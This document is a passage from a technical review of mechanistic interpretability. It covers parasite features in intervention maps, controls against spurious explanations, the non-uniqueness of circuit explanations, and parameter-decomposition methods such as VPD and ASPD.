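The researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to look for parasites in real models. Each map rotated a layer's whole state, stretched two of the resulting coordinates, and swapped one of the two.

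They first tested the false rule from the example. They gave Pythia 1B phrases such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and trained the map to make a female subject produce "are" and a male one "is". On new sentences, swaps at the subject strongly shifted the model towards the verb the false rule predicted. Pure rotations had a weaker effect in Pythia 1B and Qwen2 1.5B, but worked about as well in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Medium's best layers, both kinds of map changed the relative probability of the two verb forms roughly twelvefold.

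This rule is implausible because the models don't follow it in ordinary use. The second task tested a serious proposal from other researchers' benchmark for interpretability methods, that a model adding two-digit numbers uses a variable for whether to carry a one. In 27 + 64 = 91, for example, 7 + 4 carries a one into the tens, so copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B. With the more flexible map, a two-dimensional subspace in layer 20 produced the predicted changes.

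If Llama relied on this subspace for the carry, removing it should spoil many of the sums that need one, and 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits do. But accuracy barely changed:

| What the researchers removed at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The subspace that the map found | 98.8% |
| Random two-dimensional subspaces (average of 10) | 99.12% |

This is strong evidence but not proof because, as the researchers acknowledge, other parts of the network could have made up for the loss. It also doesn't rule out a carry variable in Llama, which could exist in a nonlinear form.

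They also devised a geometric test. They moved the state of a random prompt to each point in the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the output changed. In a plot of the results for the carry task, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. The gender task showed the same pattern. For comparison, they trained a mapping on the real rule that singular subjects take singular verbs. There, prompts with singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively.

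It is safer to look at which region the ordinary inputs lie in than to rely on the two diagonals being perpendicular, which the researchers emphasise in the parasitic cases. These maps stretch the space, which changes the angles between directions but can't move a point across a boundary. In the (g, n) example, every input lies on the singular side, whatever the subject's gender, so the gender rule is clearly wrong.

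### Interpretability illusions and unnatural activations

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had already described a special case in 2024, which they called an *interpretability illusion*. In this case, which includes the (g, n) example, the discriminative direction has no effect on the output, and the steering direction is dormant, meaning that it doesn't distinguish between the inputs until someone intervenes. They argued that such a patch misrepresents the network because it uses a direction that later layers ignore.

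Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature can also lie partly along an ignored direction. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) For example, if singular subjects put the layer in the state (−0.5, −0.5) and plural subjects put it in (0.5, 0.5), the feature for grammatical number lies along the diagonal, even though nothing uses g. Swapping along the diagonal is harmless here because it only moves the layer from one ordinary state to another.

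A checker can tell these cases apart by leaving the ignored direction out of the swap and copying only n. If the number information is genuine, the verb still changes. In the gender example, the verb does not change, because n is the same in the source and the base.

This check doesn't catch every parasite, because the model may use the discriminative direction for something else. For example, a model needs a subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", so later layers don't ignore it. According to *Parasite Features*, the link to verbs is spurious because the two directions are causally independent. The paper suggests two signs of independence: the directions concern unrelated features of the data, or moving along one does not shift the point on the other at which the output changes. The first sign is clear for gender and verb number. It is absent for addition, where a carry does affect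 the tens digit, so the case against the carry feature depends on the geometry and the ablation.

Satchel Grant and colleagues (2025) studied the activations that interventions create. They use the term *divergent representations* for those the network would not produce in ordinary use. Some are harmless because they differ from ordinary activations only in ways that later layers ignore. Others activate hidden pathways and change the output for reasons unrelated to normal operation. The patched state (0, 0.5) is divergent because g is never 0 and n is never positive on the test sentences. The matching condition of Craver, Glennan and Povich guards against this danger.

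Comparing patched activations with ordinary ones is therefore worthwhile, but some parasites will pass this check. If the same layer also handles sentences with plural subjects, then 0.5 is a normal value for n, so the patched state may be close to one the network often produces, though not for these inputs.

### Controls for a suspicious match

The most basic control is to repeat the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same kind of map, the same data and the same amount of training. If the copy scores as well, as also happens with labels for SAE features, the result is not evidence of what the network has learned. But a trained network can also score below its random copy. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter Pythia models did, perhaps because their activations had come to point in too few directions for the map to extract the information it needed.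 A low score for the random copy also doesn't rule out a parasite, which may rely on a steering direction that exists only because of training.

The checker should also fit the same kind of map to an algorithm that the network certainly doesn't follow. In the carry task, the researchers required the swap to change the sum by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. No method of addition treats a carry as worth 7, for example, but the map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Its success with 10 is very weak evidence that Llama has a carry variable, since the map would probably have succeeded even without one.

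The false algorithm should be about as easy to fit as the proposed one. The algorithm that stores the first object in the equality task would be a bad choice, because even the nonlinear maps couldn't fit it, so almost any proposal would fit better. If the proposal has one two-valued variable, a false algorithm that also has one is a fair comparison.

Ablation can also give misleading results. In the (g, n) example, removing both directions would damage the model's verbs because the model uses n. A checker might conclude that the whole subspace matters and accept the gender rule. Removing g alone would show that the verbs don't depend on it. The checker should ablate the discriminative direction separately where possible, and compare the damage with that from random directions. Ablation also requires a task that the network can already do, so the researchers couldn't use it on the gender rule.

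Finally, the checker should keep the map fixed and change the inputs in a way that is irrelevant according to the explanation. New names exposed the match with the random Pythia model, but new words did not expose another parasite, in which the topic of a review controlled its sentiment. The researchers trained a map on Llama 3.1 8B to link entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative", then tested it on nouns and adjectives that were not in its training data, such as those in "The concert was impressive and rewarding". If the false rule held, copying the topic from the same sentence about a breakfast would make "negative" more likely, although both sentences are favourable. On average, such swaps raised the probability of the word that the false rule predicted, relative to the other word, by a factor of 37.

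The quickest way to refute the rule about reviews is to run the network without intervening on it. If the rule were right, Llama would label a glowing review of a meal negative, and it doesn't. The carry algorithm passes this test because it gives the right answer to every ordinary sum, so the evidence against it had to come from ablation, geometry and false algorithms.

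## Looking for rival explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation can pass these controls. Parasite features come from the map, but rival explanations can exist even when the map has no fault, as with the two descriptions of the AND network. Researchers have looked for rivals by listing every explanation of a tiny network and by analysing one language model in thousands of slightly different ways.

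### What it means to identify an explanation

In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Suppose every receipt from a café is for one coffee and one cake, with a total of 7 euros. The coffee could cost 3 euros and the cake 4, or the coffee 2 and the cake 5. More receipts for the same order wouldn't rule out either possibility. A receipt for two coffees would determine both prices, as would the assumption that a cake costs one euro more than a coffee.

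In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. They define an explanation as an algorithm and a statement of where in the network each step happens. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but disagree about the algorithm or its location.

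One way to look for rival explanations is a *circuit-first* search, which finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its neurons. Another is an *algorithm-first* search, which starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that represent its variables, as distributed alignment search does.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers to compute logic functions. One of them computes XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ, and has three neurons in each hidden layer. These are the explanations that passed:

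| What they searched for | What counted as passing | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Correct answers with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Every neuron's activation fits a logic gate applied to the neurons that feed it | 45,543 |
| Locations for two candidate algorithms | An IIA of 100% | 159 |

Both algorithms passed, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, but adding functions beyond about four didn't reduce them further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone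 contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These numbers partly reflect how permissive the tests were. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers by itself. Nobody checked what the network could do without the circuit, which Wang and colleagues' completeness test does. The interpretations only had to fit ordinary runs, and two binary inputs have just four combinations. Stricter tests would shorten these lists, though not necessarily to one entry each.

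### Two readings of the same neurons

Méloux and colleagues print part of the output for another XOR network, which has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One circuit has 24 interpretations. Call its two first-layer neurons p and q. The activation of each falls as the number of 1s in the input rises. An explanation made of logic gates needs every neuron to be either 0 or 1, so it has to include a threshold:

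| Inputs | Activation of p | p with a threshold of −0.003 | p with a threshold of 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | between the thresholds | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower threshold, p computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. With the higher threshold, it computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. The same is true of q, with thresholds of 0.230 and 0.693. In one interpretation on the list, p computes NAND and q computes NOR, and in another it is the reverse.

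In both interpretations, a second-layer neuron r computes "if NAND then NOR", and the output is the opposite of r. On (0, 0), NAND and NOR are both 1, so r is 1 and the output is 0. On (0, 1), NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so r is 0 and the output is 1. On (1, 1), both are 0, and an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true, so r is 1 and the output is 0. The output is therefore XOR, regardless of which neuron computes NAND and which computes NOR.

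But the two interpretations imply different outputs when we run the network on the base (0, 0) and copy in p's activation from the source (0, 1). If p is NAND, its value is 1 on both inputs, so the output should stay at 0. If p is NOR, its value changes from 1 to 0, so r becomes 0 and the output becomes 1.

The algorithm-first search required such a swap, but the circuit-first search did not. Every location the algorithm-first search accepted in this network put AND or its opposite in q, never in p. This favours reading p as NOR, although that search tested the whole network and the circuit is only part of it.

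The algorithm-first search also left a choice open. For the formula "NAND and OR", it found NAND in q, but OR could be in p or in a third neuron, s, with a perfect score either way. The search scores a proposal only on the neurons it mentions, so a perfect score for s doesn't show that p is irrelevant. Swapping p alone would test that. (The published list also includes two longer formulas. By the paper's own definition of IIA, they predict different results for some of the same swaps, so not every score on the list can be perfect.)

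### Which differences matter

Some of these disagreements are only about labels. The search also accepted the formula "not (AND or NOR)", which differs from "NAND and OR" only in which state of each neuron counts as 1, so each variable in one formula matches a single variable in the other. In the AND network, however, g₁ and g₂ each mix h₁ and h₂, so the variables do not match one to one.

Explanations can also differ harmlessly in how detailed they are. Someone could say only that r registers whether the inputs are equal and that the output reverses it. That explanation is compatible with both readings of p and q, which conflict only when someone says what p does.

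Other cases are less clear. Two of the 24 interpretations agree about p, q and r, but in one the output is 1 exactly when r is 0, while the other also requires t, a second-layer neuron, to be 1. They give different outputs only if r and t are both 0, which no ordinary input produces. An intervention could create that state, so the difference is real, but it doesn't matter for predicting the network's outputs on ordinary inputs.

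Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that requirements depend on the task. A simple classifier can use any reversible linear mixture of the variables. Steering a model may need only the right subspace, but editing one item of knowledge requires the individual variable.

### A formal test of equivalence

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To allow for approximate equivalence, it measures how far an implementation of one interpretation can be from the nearest implementation of the other.

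This definition correctly treats "NAND and OR" and "not (AND or NOR)" as equivalent. Whether it treats the two readings of p and q as equivalent depends on which alignment maps the researcher allows. If any neuron can hold any variable, the two readings have the same implementations, because they use the same formula. That is sensible for comparing two networks, where the order of the neurons is arbitrary, but it doesn't help someone who is about to change p.

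Nobody can list every implementation, so the paper offers an approximation called *congruity*, which compares two networks without interpreting either. The researcher makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour. The test is whether a variant's activations are more like those of the network it came from than those of the other network. Two sets of activations are alike if a linear map can turn each into the other. With n variants of each network, if s of the 2n comparisons favour the variant's own network, then

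congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks are indistinguishable, about half the comparisons favour each, so s is close to n and congruity is close to 1. If every variant is closer to its own network, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

The researchers tried this on transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The low congruity between families fits earlier reports that they use different circuits.

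High congruity is a reason to hope that an explanation of a small model also holds for a larger one. But it can't show which of two explanations is right, because the method doesn't specify any explanation.

### One network, many analysts

Rival explanations can also arise when analysts make different reasonable choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much this matters for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The EU's AI Act motivated the study because it requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, and a circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst found a different one.

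Using only options from published work, Mahale varied seven choices: what the search optimises, the kind of ablation, how the sentences were corrupted, the metric, the cut-off for the circuit's size, the prompt format, and the random seed that picks the prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cut-off. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

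Fixed rules then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how spread out the circuit is. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, lowered the figure only to 59%.

Much of the disagreement came from circuits of different sizes. Among circuits of the same size, statements about layers alone differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore find some real structure, but two analysts would still often contradict each other.

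Mahale found that these circuits were not functionally interchangeable, whereas Makou and colleagues found that the circuits in their own experiments were different routes to the same computation. Mahale tested whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

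The study doesn't show that GPT-2 has thousands of good rival explanations. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing between the two names. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, so their low kappa reflects only differences in which few prompts they got wrong. A fairer comparison would include only circuits that do the task well. The study also covers just one model and one task.

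### Stating what a claim depends on

Lin and Liu argue that researchers often confuse validation with identification. A high score for faithfulness or IIA shows that an explanation fits, but doesn't rule out rivals that fit too. In their ten-paper audit, only two papers clearly distinguished validation from identification, and both were mainly about how such methods fail.

They also had two people code 30 papers. Depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled, between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it. None appeared to have a section on assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal one. The ten-paper audit is better evidence on that point because its coder searched the main texts, although there was only one coder and the papers were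 deliberately selected.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper should:

1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

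For the XOR circuit, an analyst would have to write down that p has two meaningful states and that s doesn't matter. There is an obvious way to check each claim. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become a formality, and want reviewers to look for real tests.

Joshi and colleagues focus on how claims are worded, using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Ablating a circuit on many prompts gives evidence about interventions. Counterfactual questions concern single cases, for example what change to the activations would have made a model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher level.

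They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about specific activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt and change one activation while keeping everything upstream the same. Their view is more plausible for claims about concepts, because researchers may not know which activations to hold fixed. Whether a circuit is the only one that fits is a separate problem, because a higher level of evidence doesn't automatically rule out other circuits.

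In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 47% to 54% had wording that could suggest more than the method supported. A language model made the initial classifications, seven models repeated them from the same instructions, and people checked only some of the work. They counted "encodes" and "the circuit" as strong claims even in hedged sentences. They point out that the study therefore measures how readers could misunderstand a paper, not whether its findings are wrong.

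### Accepting several explanations or demanding one

One response is to accept several explanations as long as they help us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different things but make the same predictions. This approach works for "NAND and OR" and "not (AND or NOR)", but not for the two readings of p, because anyone who wants to control the output through p needs to know which reading is right.

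A method that predicts well can also fail in new situations. Joshi and colleagues cite classifiers built on SAE features that stopped working well when the kind of data changed.

Researchers who want a unique explanation can add constraints. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to give a causal reason for leaving anything out. In the XOR network, anyone who locates OR in s would then have to show that p doesn't matter.

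Another option is to collect more informative data. Joshi and colleagues describe a *sparse shift autoencoder*, which learns from pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts. If the differences are varied enough, it provably recovers the concepts that change, apart from their order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. The network may also never use a concept, even one that is uniquely recovered, so the researcher still has to intervene to check.

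### Whether explanatory virtues pick a winner

Philosophers of science have long suggested choosing between theories by their virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this to interpretability, partly because two research teams had published inconsistent explanations of the same model. They define a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, and consider three the most important for choosing between explanations:

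- *Simplicity* can mean the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently.
- *Fruitfulness* is how probable the explanation makes data that nobody had when they proposed it.
- An explanation E is *hard to vary* if no small edit to it would increase log P(data | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity.

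They also value *unification*, or scope, which means accounting for many observations together instead of one at a time.

None of this separates the two readings of p and q when the only evidence comes from ordinary runs. Both use the same gates and have the same length, so they are equally simple, and they fit the data equally well. They therefore have the same value of log P(data | E) − k(E). Fruitfulness can separate them once someone copies p from (0, 1) into (0, 0), but then the result of the experiment decides between them.

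Ayonrinde and Jaburi are hopeful about *compact proofs*, which use an explanation to prove a minimum level of accuracy for the network. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee with a shorter proof. Compact proofs don't help here either, because exchanging the roles of p and q changes neither the guarantee nor the length of the proof. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote, no one knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

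Setting r and t to 0 together would be a better way to decide whether the output depends on t than choosing the shorter explanation. An explanation in which the output doesn't depend on t is shorter, but it could still be wrong.

Unification is more useful, because it suggests an explanation that the search excluded by allowing only two-valued variables. Perhaps p and q each roughly encode the number of 1s in the input, with activations that fall as the count rises. This would explain why either neuron can be interpreted as NAND or NOR. Whether this explanation is simpler depends on how simplicity is measured, since it uses one quantity instead of two but gives that quantity three values. We could test it by copying p's activation on input (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). NOR is 0 on both inputs, so if p matters only as NOR, the swap should not change r's activation. If r depends on the count,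 the swap should change it.

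## Deriving the parts from the network instead of assuming them

Simplicity was not enough to decide between two readings of the same neurons, but it may be more useful earlier, in choosing the parts. Several research groups now specify what a good division of a network should achieve and use an optimisation procedure to find one. This replaces an assumption about which parts exist with an assumption about what makes a division good.

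### Splitting up the weights

An SAE divides up a network's activations, whereas *parameter decomposition* divides up its weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method that trains a set of pieces to meet three requirements:

- *Faithfulness*: the pieces add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality*: on any one input, a few pieces are enough to reproduce the network's output.
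- *Simplicity*: each piece involves as few layers, and as few directions within a layer, as possible.

All three are based on the idea that the shortest accurate description is the best. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is accurate, but Braun and colleagues consider it needlessly long.

Take the weights that lead into the AND network's hidden layer. One way to split them gives a piece that carries x₁ to h₁ and a piece that carries x₂ to h₂. Another gives a *total* piece, which adds (x₁ + x₂)/2 to both units, and a *difference* piece, which adds (x₁ − x₂)/2 to h₁ and subtracts it from h₂. Both pairs add up to the original weights, and all four pieces are equally simple. But the number of pieces needed to keep the output the same is different:

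| x₁, x₂ | Input pieces needed | Total and difference pieces needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | none |
| 1, 0 | x₁ | total |
| 0, 1 | x₂ | total |
| 1, 1 | both | total |
| Average number | 1 | 0.75 |

The total wins, because the difference never affects the output. Minimality therefore gives a verdict on the AND network, which interventions alone could not.

In a real network, nobody can test every combination of pieces on every input. Braun and colleagues estimated each piece's importance from gradients and kept the k most important, so they had to guess k in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the need to guess. They write each weight matrix W as

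W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the incoming activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along one direction, u. A small additional network predicts the importance g of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole, while a piece with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. A penalty pushes every g towards 0, so a piece should keep a high g only if the network needs it. The requirements can conflict, and the researchers acknowledge that they set the balance according to how much they care about each one.

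Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test harder. Their method, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the values of r that do the most damage. The full objective has five terms:

loss = β₁·(output error, worst r found) + β₂·(output error, random r) + β₃·(sum of gᵖ) + β₄·(frequency penalty) + β₅·(squared gap between W and the sum of the pieces)

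The researchers lower the power p during training. The frequency penalty discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs on different inputs. The third term doesn't discourage these, because the network needs one piece on each input either way. The frequency penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency itself, so it is larger for one piece needed on half the inputs than for two pieces each needed on a quarter.

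Requiring the output to stay the same under every combination of ablations also discourages feature splitting. A division equivalent to an SAE's "blue square" feature would keep the pieces for x₁ and x₂ but use the total piece instead of both on (1, 1). The x₁ piece would then count as unnecessary on that input. But restoring it raises h₁ from 1 to 2 and the output from 0.5 to 1.5, so this division fails the test.

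### From toy models to a language model

Braun and colleagues started with the small network that represents five features in two dimensions. Standard matrix factorisation could find at most two pieces in it, but their method found five. These pointed almost exactly in the expected directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. The five-feature case was fragile and needed a special adjustment. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996.

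Braun and colleagues regard the expected pieces in this example as the true mechanisms because they meet the same three requirements: they add up to the weights, are simple, and are needed only when their own feature is present. Finding them shows that the optimisation works, but it is weak evidence that the requirements identify a network's real parts.

The next example is better in this respect because the task defines the functions. A network with 50 neurons had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. The method found a piece for each of the 100 functions, although some pieces also computed part of another function. The results were similar when the 50 neurons were split between two layers, but with more of this overlap.

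*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 Small, but on only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. According to the paper, most of the network's weights are unused with so little data, and training can write new computation into the unused pieces, which then no longer describe GPT-2.

The four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is the largest network that anyone has decomposed as a whole (apart from its token embeddings). VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000. Each token position needed 205 of them on average. The model's prediction loss was 2.71 with its original weights, 2.84 when the unneeded pieces were randomly weakened, and 2.94 when they were removed. The model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its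 training, so the needed pieces leave out much of what it learned.

Some of the pieces span several components of the architecture. Many heads in one layer attend to recent tokens, and ablating a single piece of the query weights greatly reduced this attention. Someone who treated each head as a separate part would have divided this behaviour among several of them.

The division is not robust to an adversary. The KL divergence (which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of ablations, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they argue that perfect robustness would be too strict. A network may contain many idle circuits whose small effects normally cancel out, and an adversary could keep only those that push the output in one direction.

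They also argue that parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions than transcoders do, because any combination of pieces is a possible setting of the network's own weights. This is true of the form the pieces can take, but many sets of pieces have that form, and the penalties determine which set results. Bushnaq and colleagues describe these penalties as proxies for computational simplicity and say they have no reason to think the proxies are optimal.

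### What the pieces have to preserve

Requiring a minimal description can also exclude real parts. In the network whose output is min(1, h₁ + h₂), with both units at 1, the minimal description marks only one unit's weights as needed. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tested this on a small transformer built to have redundant mechanisms, and the decomposition missed many of them. By this standard, some of the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit might not count as parts.

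Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone give no reason to prefer one, so they also use evidence from the activations. Their method, ASPD, learns sparse features of the residual stream, as an SAE does, and each feature switches one piece of a weight matrix on or off. The features have to reconstruct the activations, and the active pieces have to reconstruct the matrix's output.

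This made it practical to decompose single matrices in much larger models, up to Qwen-3-8B. Cao and colleagues tested whether each piece responded to one kind of text by giving a language model four passages that activated the piece and one that activated a different piece, then asking for the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 62% for ASPD, while VPD's 20% was no better than chance. VPD may have done badly because it learns from errors in the final output, many layers after the matrix. Adding a penalty for errors in the matrix's own output improved VPD.

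That penalty also changes which parts are selected. If the pieces in the AND network have to preserve both hidden units, the input pieces still average 1 per input. The total and difference pieces average 1.25, because both are needed on (1, 0) and (0, 1) and only the total is needed on (1, 1). Preserving the hidden layer therefore favours the two inputs, whereas preserving only the output favours the total. Both are valid choices of what to preserve in the same network.

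Cao and colleagues also leave out VPD's requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because the requirement had mixed or negative effects. Omitting it may be sensible in practice, but it removes the protection against a special piece for (1, 1).

### Recovering variables up to a known ambiguity

Identifiability theory is about when a learned representation must match the unknown factors assumed to have produced the data. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that this match cannot be guaranteed without labels or some further structure. A common choice is to assume that the factors are independent.

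Independence can distinguish the two descriptions of the AND network. If the inputs are separate coin flips, h₁ and h₂ are independent. But g₁ and g₂ are not, because if g₁ is 0, g₂ must be 0 too, and if g₁ is 0.71, g₂ must be 0.71 or −0.71. Someone who assumes independent variables must therefore choose h₁ and h₂. If both inputs were instead drawn independently from the same bell curve, though, g₁ and g₂ would also be independent, and independence could not distinguish the two descriptions. The argument also leaves out what the network does with its hidden units.

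Many results of this kind recover each factor up to two harmless ambiguities, the order of the factors and a reversible change to each one, such as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But a concept may need several coordinates, and other results recover only whole blocks of coordinates, leaving the axes inside each block undetermined. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask whether an intervention on such a block keeps its meaning when the block's coordinates change.

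They illustrate what can go wrong with two binary variables, each in its own block, and the translation

T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂).

Call the new variables y₁ and y₂. No information is lost, because x₁ equals y₁ XOR y₂. Now set x₁ to 0, which leaves x₂ as it was:

| x₂ | y₁, y₂ before, if x₁ was 0 | y₁, y₂ before, if x₁ was 1 | y₁, y₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

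In the new variables, setting x₁ to 0 means copying y₂ into y₁, so the two are always equal afterwards. Computing either x₁ or x₂ now requires y₂, so they can no longer be computed from separate sets of variables. Every prediction still holds if the experimenter translates the intervention too, but the new model has no separate part for x₁. The same translation turns the B circuit into the D circuit, apart from the order of the variables and which value counts as 1.

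Their main theorem applies to a fixed division into blocks. A reversible change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it consists of a change of coordinates within each block, optionally followed by a reordering in which each block's label moves with its coordinates.

A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose the blocks are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, and the explanation uses only x₁ XOR x₂ and x₃ XOR x₄. Replacing x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃, and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃, mixes the blocks. But the two copies of x₃ cancel, so x₁ XOR x₂ is unchanged and the explanation still holds. An explanation that uses less of the detail in each block can remain valid under more changes.

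Rotating h₁ and h₂ by 45 degrees in the AND network is safe if they form one block, but not if each is its own block. The theorem describes what follows from either division but gives no basis for choosing between them, and Zaghw and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the blocks and the abstraction.

Some theories do supply blocks, but they require an assumption about how the factors combine. *Additive decoders*, for example, assume that the activations are a sum of contributions, each depending on only one block. This assumption is testable because, if colour and shape are separate blocks, changing red to blue should change the activations by the same amount for a square as for a circle.

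Zaghw and colleagues trained small autoencoders on artificial data of this kind. They edited one block in a reference model and transferred the edit to independently trained models. The edits had nearly the intended effect, with a normalised error of at most 0.012. But only four of the ten other models reconstructed the data well enough to be included. The autoencoders also had the same additive structure as the data, and the researchers used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts.

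### When separate analyses agree

If several analyses find the same parts, this could be because the parts are really there. The evidence from VPD is mixed. Increasing its capacity eightfold left the number of pieces in regular use between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew with capacity. But runs with different random seeds found rather different pieces. The average cosine similarity between a piece and its closest match in another run was only 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with about 0.13 for both before training.

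This also weakens one argument that VPD avoids feature splitting. Only 2.7% of the pieces from the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for transcoder features. But a match required a similarity above 0.5, so many pieces may have had no match. The steady number of pieces is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

Transcoders trained to reconstruct each layer's activations had an agreement of 0.81 across seeds, which fell to 0.44 when they had to reproduce the network's final output instead, as VPD does. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the objective, because matching every activation restricts the solution more than matching the output, whether or not the network uses everything in those activations.

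The AND network is an extreme case. A procedure that minimizes the number of pieces needed to preserve the output should find the total from every starting point, while one that preserves the hidden layer should find the two inputs. Each procedure would give the same result on every run, but the two results would differ. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and they consider agreement across seeds less important than mechanistic faithfulness. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder to call any one set of pieces *the* mechanisms.

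Agreement between methods is more informative when their assumptions differ. ASPD found pieces of GPT-2 Small's weights that match the three main steps of Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, without using circuit labels. This match supports the proposed roles, but it is weaker evidence that heads are the right units, because both analyses describe the circuit head by head.

Neurons are another point of comparison, because finding them requires no second training process. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both when the prompt is about a program that cracks passwords (John the Ripper) and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The text that activates this neuron suggests two unrelated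 functions, but the neuron makes the same contribution in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and proposes that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. This work, along with the small agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues found, makes neurons much better candidates for the parts than they seemed a few years ago. But these studies all start from neurons, so they can't show that mixtures of neurons would do worse. Finding out would require running the same tests on random mixtures and on learned pieces.

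### Testing the assumption behind the parts

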